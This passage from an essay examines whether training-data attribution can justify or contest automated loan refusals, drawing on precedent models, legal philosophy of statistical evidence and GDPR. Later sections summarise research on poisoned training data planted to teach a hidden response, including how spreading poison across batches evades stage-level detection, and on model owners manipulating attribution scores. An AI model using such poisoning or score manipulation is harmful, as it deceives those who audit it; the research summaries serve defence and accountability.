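The orders are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. For the phone customers, deriving them by regression instead of correlation raised consistency from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent, which van Woerkom and colleagues take as a point in favour of regression. But the switch also raised the number of landmarks from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010, so under the new orders most cases had no other case that forced their outcome, and therefore few chances to conflict with one another.

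Some orders should not be in the model at all. Van Woerkom and colleagues left race out of their own COMPAS analysis but use it to illustrate a technical problem with correlations. Ordering racial groups by correlation ranked white people as least prone to reoffend, while ordering them by each group's reoffending rate ranked Asian people lowest. Neither method can settle whether race may be considered. A lender that wants its precedents to justify its decisions should base its orders on law and published policy, where applicants can object to them, and use the data only as a check.

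Other features have no fixed direction. Prakken and Ratsma mention blood pressure, which can indicate disease when it is low or high. The invented welfare benefit in the table helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. It requires the hospital to be near if the spouse is an in-patient and far if an out-patient, so distance by itself favours neither outcome. The correlation method gave distance a coefficient of 0.001 and the regression gave it −0.01. That small difference reversed the order and accounts for the gap between 71.1 and 48.5 per cent.

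When van Woerkom and colleagues dropped distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the cases to match, consistency rose to 100 per cent. A lender cannot drop features that matter, but it can often combine them. For example, the same debt is harder to repay on a smaller income, and a single dimension for the share of income spent on repayments would capture much of this interaction.

Precedent can still be useful when it leaves gaps, since courts rely on it and still face undecided cases every day. A system can refer such cases to a person. The Dutch police use the result model in a similar way, to help staff classify web shops that may be fraudulent. But the lender must not cite a merely similar case as if it settled the matter.

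### Language models and free text

The proposal is least useful when the training data are ordinary text. A banking textbook or a forum argument has no outcome, no list of dimensions and no ordering, so it cannot force the outcome of a later case. If a general-purpose language model refuses a loan, almost none of its training data could serve as a precedent in Horty's sense.

The lender could build a set of precedents separately. Staff would record each past application under agreed dimensions, such as income, debts and missed payments, along with the decision. Researchers have long prepared court judgments for legal reasoning programs this way. The work is slow, and people may disagree about how to interpret the evidence, such as whether a letter from an employer shows a "stable job". The quality of the precedents depends on these interpretations.

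With such a set, though, it no longer matters that the language model learned from text, because the lender can compare the model's decisions with the precedents and with one another, as van Woerkom did with COMPAS. He cites a language model that changed its answer on whether a law applied to a case when only details such as the person's name and religion changed. This showed that the model had treated two like cases differently, without anyone having to trace its answer to a training document.

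## Other people's records as evidence about one person

A past borrower's default may be evidence that a similar applicant would default too, but it is not a precedent for refusing anyone. When a lender runs attribution on its risk model to explain a refusal, it gets back records of other people, whose defaults the applicant had no part in. Since the 1970s, legal philosophers have argued about whether facts like these can be enough to decide a case against someone, mostly using a few invented lawsuits.

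### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

A thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue one of the thousand, John, and their only evidence is these two numbers. The probability that John got in without paying is 99 per cent. A civil court normally needs only a probability above 50 per cent, yet most people think it would be wrong to find against him. They would accept a finding against him if a video showed him climbing the fence, even if such videos were misleading one time in a hundred.

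Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss this case alongside one about a bus that causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw which company's bus it was, but Blue Bus runs 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's testimony and typically reject the market-share evidence, although the chance of error is the same.

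The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls such cases paradoxes of legal proof. The bus example is based on a real case. According to *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning in January 1941, and she could not identify the bus. She sued the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street, and lost.

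The lender's table of 100 past borrowers, 60 of whom defaulted, resembles the market share. It gives the new applicant a 0.6 probability of default, although no one has observed the applicant do anything.

### A causal link to the right fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people want a causal connection between the evidence and the fact in dispute, which these cases lack. In her version, a cab causes an accident, and Red Cab operates six of the ten cabs in town. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, the drunkenness could explain both crashes. Thomson calls all three kinds of evidence **individualised evidence**. The six-in-ten figure is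 not individualised, because it neither explains the accident nor results from it, and no common cause links them.

Statistics can be individualised evidence too. Suppose a job applicant says an employer rejected them because of their race, and shows that the racial make-up of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

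Thomson concedes that a causal link need not make a claim more probable. She thinks it matters because it keeps a correct verdict from being a matter of luck. If Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of a lottery's hundred tickets, he can be 95 per cent sure that Bert will lose, but he does not know it, even if Bert does lose. Likewise, a jury that relies on market share does not know that its verdict is correct, even if it is.

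Attribution also finds causal links, but they run from a training record to the model's output. In Thomson's witness example, the link runs from the accident to the evidence. Proving that a jury relied on Red Cab's market share would not make that share evidence about the particular cab in the accident. Similarly, proving that a model relied on a stranger's default does not connect that default to the applicant.

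Another person's record can sometimes meet Thomson's demand. If three past borrowers defaulted because their factory was cutting wages, and the applicant works there, the same cause threatens the applicant's repayments. But the lender would have to find out why the borrowers defaulted, and can't learn that from the influence of their records.

Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, objects that statistics often do depend on what the defendant did. If 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, the figure would have been 98 had one of them refused. This is true of the prisoners and of John at the stadium, but it does not help the lender, whose table contains only other people's records and would be the same whatever this applicant went on to do.

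### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by **sensitivity**. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In their lottery example, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know, before seeing the result, that their ticket lost. Someone who checks the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of error, including misprints, is also one in a million. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same.

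The witness to the bus accident is like the newspaper. If a red bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but Blue Bus would still run 70 per cent of the buses.

The leave-one-out effect is also counterfactual, but it concerns a change to the records. To test sensitivity, we keep the records and suppose that the applicant would repay. The refusal based on the table of five fails this test, because an applicant in that band who was certain to repay would get the same estimate of 0.6.

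Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should follow this intuition for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a criminal justice system that convicts only on the kind of evidence that gives knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

Their legal argument is about incentives. If courts convict on attendance figures, John has no reason to buy a ticket, because the figures will be practically the same whether he buys one or not. Similarly, a lender gives people a reason to keep up their payments if it considers their own payment history, but not if it judges them only by a band they cannot leave. Chiao doubts that the effect on whether people obey the law would usually be large, since they also obey it for moral and social reasons and many never expect to end up in court.

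Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, prefer the philosopher Martin Smith's account, which judges evidence by whether it would take a special explanation for it to be misleading. If a video shows a prisoner hitting a guard and the prisoner is innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as tampering. If the evidence is only that 99 of 100 prisoners took part, no special explanation is needed for this prisoner to be the one who refused. By this test, too, the lender's table is bare statistics. Four in ten of its borrowers repaid, so it would take no special explanation for the applicant to repay.

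### When the numbers may be enough

Some writers accept the verdicts that others find troubling. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a Blue Bus case in which the company is 80 per cent likely to be responsible. Finding against the company would be wrong in 20 out of 100 such cases, compared with 80 for finding in its favour. A court that cares equally about both kinds of mistake should therefore find against it. But all 20 mistakes would fall on Blue Bus, which would pay for its competitors' accidents as well as its own.

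Much as a reliabilist would, Chiao also defends statistical evidence by looking at how well a rule sorts people over many cases. The rule "Convict everyone who was in the yard" does not pick out the one innocent prisoner. But if the suspects had originally included another 9,900 people in the town, all innocent, the same rule would have cleared 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Similarly, the lender's table cannot distinguish applicants within a band who will repay from those who will not, but it may do so quite well across all applicants.

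Chiao adds that some legal questions are themselves about risk. A judge deciding on bail has to establish whether the accused is likely to flee, not whether they will. Lending is similar, so the paradoxes are less of a problem for lenders than for courts. The lender's rule is to refuse people whose risk is above 0.5, so a sound default rate among similar borrowers bears directly on the decision. But the lender has to be careful about what it tells the applicant. Thomson says that Alfred should not tell Bert "I know you will lose", though he may say that it is highly probable. Likewise, a lender with only the table can say that the risk is high, but not that this applicant would default.

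Schmidt and colleagues think that even predictions need individualised evidence when a court uses them in sentencing. They discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison partly because of a high COMPAS risk score. The state's supreme court acknowledged that COMPAS "does not predict the specific likelihood that an individual offender will re-offend", but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis. Schmidt and colleagues would give more weight to evidence from a relative who has watched the offender's behaviour get worse for years, because it would then need an explanation if the offender did not commit another crime.

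Their argument is weaker for loans, where nobody is being punished. Even there, an applicant's own missed payments are comparable to the relative's testimony. They are better grounds for a refusal than a stranger's default, because the money troubles behind them may also cause a future default by the applicant.

### One record, a sample and a list of top examples

If default rates can be a reason to refuse a loan, each record behind the rate may also be a small reason, depending on how the lender selected the record.

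Suppose the true default rate in the band is either 0.6, which is above the lender's threshold, or 0.4, which is below it. The lender draws past borrowers at random and finds *d* defaults and *r* repayments. The strength of this evidence is the probability of the result if the rate is 0.6, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.4:

$$\frac{0.6^{d}\,0.4^{r}}{0.4^{d}\,0.6^{r}}=1.5^{\,d-r}.$$

A single default gives a ratio of 1.5, which is very weak support for the higher rate. The five records, three defaults and two repayments, also give 1.5, so the whole table supports the higher rate no more strongly than one randomly chosen default. With 60 defaults and 40 repayments, the ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

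Suppose the lender runs attribution on the table of 100 and shows the applicant the ten records that raised the estimate most. Every default raised it and every repayment lowered it, so all ten will be defaults. They would also all be defaults if the table held only ten defaults and 90 repayments. With 100 records, a list of ten defaults is practically certain whether the true rate is 0.6 or 0.4, so the ratio is 1 and the list supports neither rate over the other. The lender could also produce a list of ten defaults for an applicant it had accepted.

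A "top" list is therefore a poor substitute for the count. To assess the refusal, the applicant needs to know how many comparable borrowers there were, how the lender chose them and how many repaid. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can measure one individual's probability, but the average over a large enough group can be measured and used to prove a model wrong. Even a large group may not be enough, because the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to, and they may differ from people it has always turned away.

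The full set of scores can be more useful than the top of the list, because it can reveal that a sample is smaller than it looks. Take a model whose estimate is a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1. If the outcomes are independent and equally variable, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

records. With 100 equal weights, this is 100. If one borrower has half the weight and fifty others have one per cent each, it is 1/0.255, or about 4. A lender that said it had relied on 51 borrowers would be telling the truth, but its evidence would be little better than four records.

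### Which group does the applicant belong to?

A large random sample must still be drawn from the right people. Suppose the refused applicant is self-employed and has lived at the same address for ten years. The lender could compare this applicant with any of these groups from its table.

| Past borrowers in the band | Number | Defaults | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Self-employed | 40 | 32 | 0.80 |
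| Ten years at the same address | 30 | 9 | 0.30 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The applicant would be refused if judged as a self-employed person and accepted if judged as a long-term resident, although every figure is correct. This is the **reference class problem**. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) states it formally: when a case belongs to two groups with different rates, and neither group contains the other, there is no unambiguous probability to assign.

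*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* quotes Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled". Here the narrowest class contains only two people, so their rate is nearly useless. A wider class gives a more stable rate, but its members are less like the applicant, and the data don't determine how wide the class should be.

A lender's scores are **calibrated** if, for example, 60 per cent of the people who receive a score of 0.6 default. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that even if the scores are calibrated for men and women separately, it does not follow that a score means the same for everyone. The applicant also belongs to many groups that the lender has not checked. Unless a model is perfect, one can always define a group that consists only of people it got wrong, and its scores will not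 be calibrated for that group.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a real problem, because one can choose a prediction method that guarantees calibration on the sets of interest. That is sensible practical advice, but someone still has to choose the sets. A lender may care only about its total losses, while a self-employed applicant wants to know whether the model is accurate for self-employed people with settled addresses.

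Courts face the same choice. Chiao describes the sentencing of a drug courier named Shonubi, where the trial court considered the average amount of heroin carried by Nigerian couriers who flew through New York's JFK airport. It could instead have looked at couriers who, like Shonubi, had day jobs as toll collectors. Following the legal scholar Mike Redmayne, Chiao replies that belonging to several classes cannot by itself block an inference, or nobody could infer anything, but the court has to defend its choice of class.

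Attribution can help show which group the model has placed an applicant in. If nearly all the influential records belong to self-employed people, the model has probably treated the applicant mainly as one of them, though that doesn't make the comparison right. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* gives the example of a woman at a club who assumed from a man's race that he was an attendant, when she could have checked whether he was wearing a uniform. A list of influential records might expose a similar mistake by a model, but someone would still have to recognise it as a mistake.

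### A right to be treated as an individual

Some applicants would object to every row of the table because they want the lender to judge them, not people like them. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) notes that if people have a right to this, algorithms violate it by design. It also reports the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's reply that decisions that seem to consider the individual are really generalisations. Chiao illustrates the reply with a judge who refuses bail after noting a defendant's demeanour, lack of steady work and drug use. The judge is also relying on untested beliefs about how such people behave.

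So the right cannot be a right to a decision without generalisations. Beeghly argues in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* that a failure to individualise also can't explain in general why stereotyping is wrong, because that account either misses some wrongful cases or fails to explain what is wrong with them.

Every rule learned from data fails for some people, and usually nobody can tell in advance for whom. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a more workable approach. It argues that a decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and that how much care is needed depends on how far the rule takes account of the person's circumstances, how uncertain it is and how much harm a mistake would do. The applicant does not have to prove that the rule made a mistake. A glance at the file might be enough for a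 small overdraft, but for a mortgage, a lender that had only the table should at least ask about the ten years at one address.

Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, understands the right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. The right allows statistical prediction only if people can anticipate which variables the authorities will use and act to avoid them. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, builds on this work but rejects predictive punishment, however fair or accurate the tool.

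Jorgensen's condition applies fairly well to lending. An applicant who knows that debt counts against them can pay some of it off and move to a lower-risk band. They can't do anything about a stranger's default, so if the lender gives them a list of influential borrowers, it should also tell them which features group them with those borrowers.

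## Using attribution to contest a decision

A list of influential borrowers may give an applicant the evidence to challenge a refusal, even though it gives them little reason to accept one. Suppose the applicant recognises one of the three people recorded as defaulters in the lender's table of five as a former colleague who repaid their loan. Correcting the clerk's mistake lowers the estimate to 0.4, so the lender should have approved the applicant's loan.

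Attribution can do much more to undermine a justification than to supply one. To defend a refusal, the lender has to show that the records were correct, relevant and numerous enough, and that the model used them sensibly. If attribution shows that the refusal depended on a false record, that can be enough for the defence to fail, but if the record is correct, the lender still has to establish everything else.

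### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeaters, which are facts that take away a justification. A **rebutting defeater** is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An **undercutting defeater** removes the evidence's support for the conclusion without supporting the opposite one.

*Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) illustrates rebutting and undercutting with a reader who believes a BuzzFeed report that an official got a witness to lie under oath. If two newspapers independently report that the official did not do this, their reports rebut the belief. If the reader instead learns that BuzzFeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal stake in the story, that undercuts the belief. The official may still be guilty, but the BuzzFeed report is no longer a good reason to think so.

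In Pollock's more exact version, if someone believes Q because they believe P, an undercutter is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true. For the lender, P is "the model rates this applicant as high risk" and Q is "this applicant is a high risk". An applicant with ten years of unbroken payments can rebut Q without any attribution method. To undercut the refusal, they have to show that the model might well have given the same rating to a good risk, which is easier if they know what the rating depended on.

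Learning that the record was mistyped undercuts the estimate of 0.6, and the corrected estimate of 0.4 then rebuts the refusal.

People can also be wrong about what their beliefs are based on. McGrath adapts Scott Sturgeon's example of a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. If she comes to think that her sense of taste is unreliable today, she has reason to doubt her verdict, even though taste played no part in it. McGrath calls this **higher-order defeat**. An inaccurate attribution list could have the same effect. If it attributes a refusal to a news story about a fraudster with the applicant's name, the lender should stop relying on the rating until it has checked, even if the story had no influence.

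The lender may be able to answer the objection by retraining the model without the news story. If it keeps getting the same rating, it has defeated the objection. Under Pollock's rules, which Koons (2021) sets out in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a defeated objection no longer defeats the conclusion. Attribution would then help the lender only by restoring whatever support the refusal had before the objection.

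### Debunking a rating

An argument that undermines a belief by explaining where it came from is called a **debunking argument**. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that it is fiction and that its author knew nothing about any such planet. Korman finds the same two premises in debunking arguments about morality, mathematics and religion. Applied to the loan, the argument runs as follows:

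1. The facts that bear on this applicant's risk do not explain the model's rating.
2. If they do not explain it, the rating is no reason to think the applicant is a high risk.
3. The rating is therefore no reason to think so.

As Korman emphasises, such arguments do not show that the belief is false. For example, an applicant whose rating came from a stranger's fraud may still be a bad risk.

A causal explanation of a belief does not always debunk it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because one remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason to hold it. According to *The epistemology of debunking argumentation* (Egeland, 2022), debunking arguments generally have a valid form, but whether one is sound depends on its particular causal explanation. "You only refused me because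 of your training data" is true of every refusal the model produces, so it is not an objection to any of them. Attribution can supply the more specific causal explanation that a debunking argument needs.

The lender could reply that a third factor explains both the rating and the risk. Suppose the rating depended on news stories about layoffs at a factory. The applicant's finances did not cause those stories, but if the applicant works there, the layoffs explain both the stories and the risk of default.

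The lender could also accept that a correct rating would be a coincidence, but offer independent evidence that the rating is correct. In Korman's example, a teacher finds that all 30 students on a class list are called Sam. This is very unlikely, but the list is still good evidence for it. The lender would similarly need evidence about the applicant that did not come from the model.

### Four conditions for a sound challenge

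An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal by pointing to a training example has to establish four things:

1. The example is faulty.
2. The fault changed the outcome.
3. The corrected data would not support the outcome.
4. The applicant is entitled to the correction.

The mistyped record in the table of five meets all four, but many challenges that look convincing fail at least one.

One ground for contesting a decision is that a training example behind it is faulty. Yang and colleagues developed a method that finds a small set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. They describe a model that graded a student's essay about a brave cyclist below an A, but would have given it an A if one essay about the mood of a memoir had been removed from the training data. They suggest that the student might reasonably object that the memoir essay is irrelevant.

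The model's grade was wrong, but the objection is weak by itself, because the training essays that helped the student may have had no more to do with cyclists. A person who can choose which examples to drop after seeing their effects can reverse many decisions. For instance, dropping any 20 defaults from the table of 100 would reverse the applicant's. The applicant therefore needs a reason to exclude an example other than its effect on them, and has to apply the same standard to the examples that helped. A false entry easily meets this test. Yang and colleagues say that people have to judge whether the examples their method finds are accurate and relevant.

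**The fault changed the outcome.** The right comparison is usually between the faulty record and a correct one, not between the faulty record and none. If *y* is the wrong label and *y*′ the right one, the influence function estimates the effect of the correction as

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(x,y,\hat\theta)-\nabla L(x,y',\hat\theta)\big].$$

For the lender's table of five, the gradients at 0.6 are −0.8 for a default and 1.2 for a repayment, so the estimated effect is

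$$\frac15\times1\times\frac12\times(-0.8-1.2)=-0.2.$$

This moves the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4, which is exactly right. The inaccuracy that affected deletion does not arise here, because the loss has the same curvature for a default and a repayment.

**The corrected data would not support the outcome.** Suppose a different model gives one past borrower half the weight in its estimate of default risk and fifty others one per cent each. A clerk recorded the first borrower's repayment as a default. Of the other fifty borrowers, 30 defaulted. The estimate is 0.50 + 0.30, or 0.80, and correcting the record lowers it to 0.30, so the error changed the outcome. But 30 of the 51 borrowers, or 59 per cent, did default. The applicant has shown that the lender's rating was unsound and should get a new decision. The lender may still refuse the loan if it can explain why a plain count is a better guide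 than its model's weights.

**The applicant is entitled to have the lender apply its rule to the correct facts.** Whether the law gives them this claim is a separate question. They have no general claim to have the faulty record itself corrected, because it is about somebody else. What they can demand also depends on what the institution can give. A lender can usually make one more loan, but a university with a fixed number of places cannot admit one student without turning away another, who did nothing wrong. It may instead owe the first student an apology and a place next year.

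### One error among a hundred

In the table of 100, correcting one wrongly recorded default lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.59. The applicant is still refused, and the corrected data support the refusal about as well as before, so the challenge fails the second and third conditions.

The applicant may still have a complaint about the lender's record-keeping, and its strength depends on how they found the error. If they checked all 100 records and found one mistake, the table is 99 per cent accurate and the refusal looks better supported than before. If they instead checked 12 of the 60 defaults at random and found that two were really repayments, the complaint is stronger. At that rate, ten of the 60 are wrong, and correcting them all would lower the estimate to 0.50, which is not above the threshold.

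Two errors out of 12 are not enough to prove this, and some of the repayments may really be defaults, which would push the estimate back up. The lender could reasonably be asked to check the whole table before relying on it again. It could not reasonably examine the ten errors one at a time and dismiss each because it moves the estimate by only a hundredth, since the second condition has to apply to all the faults together.

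### How well the searches work

For a bigger model, an applicant would need a method that finds a set of examples worth checking. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the earlier removal method to look for examples whose relabelling would reverse a prediction. Relabelling usually takes fewer examples than removal. In the table of 100, relabelling ten defaults reverses the refusal, whereas removal takes 20. In their tests, relabelling less than 2 per cent of the training data was often enough.

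The table compares the two methods on simple classifiers, with text represented by the words it contains. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of predictions for which the method found a set. The second is the percentage for which retraining on the changed data reversed the prediction.

| Data | Removing examples | Relabelling examples |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78, 78 | 100, 72 |
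| Student essays | 12, 11 | 77, 40 |
| Hate speech | 67, 60 | 99, 87 |
| Tweets | 99, 91 | 100, 75 |
| Loan defaults | not tested | 61, 49 |

Relabelling finds a set more often, but the sets it finds are less reliable. On the loan data, one in five did not actually reverse the prediction. The conditions were also easy, because the classifiers satisfy the assumptions of the influence function, which most neural networks do not. An applicant with such a set should ask the lender to check it by retraining the model before either side relies on it.

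To test whether the sets contain real faults, Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 training examples in a hate speech dataset. The model trained on this data classified the comment "We will never forget their heroism" as hate. The method traced this to one of the mislabelled examples, the text "TRUTH NO LIE", relabelled as hate. Someone looking for training examples that resembled the comment would probably have missed it.

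They also planted a bias in the loan data. They gave 40 per cent of borrowers an arbitrary tag, X, and the rest a tag Y, then relabelled 90 per cent of the creditworthy borrowers with tag X as defaulters. When the model misclassified someone with tag X, on average 60 per cent of the records in the set had been falsified, compared with 23 per cent for people with tag Y. The difference would help an investigator find the falsified records. But about 40 per cent of the records in the sets for people with tag X had not been falsified, so the lender cannot treat a set as a list of errors.

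A small set can also be a warning. As the researchers raised the share of wrong labels from zero to 30 per cent, the sets became smaller, but the model's accuracy hardly fell. A lender that monitored only accuracy might not notice how small a change to the training data would reverse its decisions.

### Which stage of training, and whose responsibility

If the lender fine-tuned a language model that another company had pretrained, a refused applicant may want to know which of the two introduced the fault. Zhang and colleagues score whole stages of training by estimating how each update changed the parameters and how that change carried through later updates. They tested the scores by retraining models with one stage left out. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 to 0.98 for the three stages of a language model that detects toxic comments, and 0.55 to 0.84 for a model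 that classifies photographs of faces.

The scores can also locate bad data. When Zhang and colleagues mislabelled some images of handwritten digits, the scores showed that the updates using those images had harmed the model, which closely matched the results of retraining. The team also tested poisoned data, examples planted to teach a model a hidden response. If the poison was concentrated in a few batches, the scores could identify those batches. They worked less well when every batch contained some, which an attacker could arrange.

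Another test divided the toxicity model's training into ten stages to find those in which the model had learned to detect mentions of race, gender or religion. Such mentions often occur in toxic comments but do not make a comment toxic. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages weakened what the model had learned about these mentions.

The upper bound on the estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of updates after a stage begins, so the scores are most reliable for late stages. The lender's fine-tuning is therefore easier to assess than the pretraining. The method also requires a record of the training run, which the two companies would have to share.

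Even accurate scores would not settle who is responsible. Suppose pretraining and fine-tuning together push the applicant's rating over the threshold, and leaving out either one would reverse the refusal. Each company can then truthfully say that the refusal depended on the other's work. Responsibility also depends on who could have foreseen the problem and who could have tested for it. The developer of a general-purpose model may never have expected anyone to use it for credit decisions, whereas the lender chose that use and had past files to test the model on. The lender also made the decision, so it has to answer the applicant, whatever it may later recover from the developer.

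### When the lender controls the evidence

An applicant normally depends on the lender for the attribution scores, and the lender has an interest in the result. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that a model owner can calculate the scores honestly but train the model so that chosen training examples look influential. On simple image classifiers, this method moved a chosen example to the top of the ranking in 64 to 88 per cent of attempts and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. It works because models that make nearly the same predictions can depend on different examples. A lender could presumably use a similar method to keep an embarrassing record off the list of influential examples.

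People who supply data can manipulate scores too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and Deng (2024) found that contributors whose pay depends on attribution could inflate that pay by at least 185 per cent. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that few studies consider participants who manipulate scores strategically.

A lender may be able to hinder a challenge without tampering with anything. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an institution can make its explanations practically impossible to contest just by choosing the method, its settings and the reference data. Attribution allows similar freedom, since methods often disagree about which documents matter. A regulator could partly guard against this by fixing the method and settings before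 any dispute arises and requiring results from a second method of a different kind.

Attribution scores are hard to check. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) considers an outsider who can retrain a model only a limited number of times. The outsider could test how well the scores predict the results of retraining, but a moderate error might mean either that no scores could do better or that the owner had altered them. For example, a company that pays contributors according to their scores could halve its payments by halving every score.

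They solve this by comparing the error of the supplied scores with the smallest error that any scores of this kind could achieve. The outsider can estimate the difference without calculating the best scores. The owner does part of the work, subject to spot checks. The number of models the outsider has to train does not depend on the size of the dataset, but making the estimate ten times as precise requires about a hundred times as many models. A regulator could do this for a modest credit model, but an individual applicant could not, and nobody could do it for a large language model at a reasonable cost.

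Cryptography offers a different check, the **zero-knowledge proof**, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to XGBoost, a decision-tree method common in finance. The lender first commits to its training data, which keeps the data hidden but prevents the lender from changing them later. It then proves that the agreed training procedure, run on those data, produces its model. For a dataset of about 30,000 credit card customers, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower connection.

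This would stop a lender from secretly training a different model to obtain convenient scores. It would not expose the clerk's mistake, because the record in the envelope would still be false. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a related system in which an auditor can request further calculations after the commitment. According to the survey, proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving what it outputs, so proofs of training for large models are still a distant prospect.

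### Other people's privacy

The lender could avoid much of this difficulty by showing the applicant the records, but they contain other people's financial histories. Removing names may not help much in a small town, where an applicant could recognise a borrower from their trade and the date of the loan.

Scores can reveal private information about people even without the records. In the lender's table, defaults and repayments have scores of opposite sign, so anyone who knows which score belongs to which borrower can tell who defaulted.

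Methods for detecting what data a model learned from carry a similar risk. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) presents an auditing tool that requires access to the model's parameters, and acknowledges that related techniques might extract sensitive information. *idSCD* (2026), which identifies the datasets a model was trained on, raises the same concern and advises readers to treat its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

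An independent reviewer could inspect the records and tell the applicant only how many were wrong and whether correcting them would change the result. But a reviewer would not have recognised the former colleague who repaid the loan. The lender could instead ask past borrowers to check their own entries. They know whether they repaid, and they would learn nothing about anyone else.

### Correcting, retraining and unlearning

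When a challenge succeeds, correcting the entry in the table of five immediately changes the estimate. Correcting a neural network's training records, however, does not change its parameters or output, so the applicant's quickest remedy is for a loan officer to set the rating aside and decide the case again.

Retraining on the corrected data removes the error from the model, but may also change the results of people not involved in the dispute. Some of those changes will come from randomness in training unless the lender reuses the original seed and data order.

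**Machine unlearning** tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never learned from certain examples, ideally without retraining it from scratch. This can take a lot of computation. Karchmer and colleagues mention a method based on datamodels that required training more than 10,000 models. Unlearning is the wrong remedy for a mistyped record. If the lender's threshold were 0.45, deleting the false default from the table of five would still leave the estimate too high, and the applicant would not get a loan that the correct data supported. Unlearning is better suited to examples that should not have been in the data at all, such as poisoned ones.

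Some researchers delete examples to change how a model treats people in general. In *Who Dunit?*, Artelt (2024) looked for training examples that increase the cost of recourse, or how much people would have to change to get a different result. Removing them lowered the average cost of recourse on a diabetes dataset and a German credit dataset, but also reduced accuracy somewhat. When Artelt tried to reduce differences between groups, the results varied greatly depending on how the data was divided into training and test sets. A lender might have good reasons to make refusals easier to reverse, but it would need to state them, because making someone's recourse harder does not make an accurate record faulty.

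Whatever the remedy, the lender has to test whether it worked. Luo and colleagues found that deleting highly ranked examples can have unpredictable effects.

The lender should also reopen the cases of everyone else it refused on the basis of the same five records, including people who never complained, because they received the same false estimate of 0.6. In a larger model, attribution could help find these people if the lender calculated the faulty record's effect on every past decision.

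## What the law asks to be shown

A lender that finds a false record in its data may reconsider applications it refused because that is right or because the law requires it. Laws on credit decisions mostly require a lender to explain how it used the applicant's own information, which a list of influential past borrowers does not show. Training data attribution is more relevant to copyright claims, because someone who sues over copying has to show where the copy came from.

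### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was very good.

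CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. These are decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where Article 22 allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the result. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier to automate decisions about contracts.)

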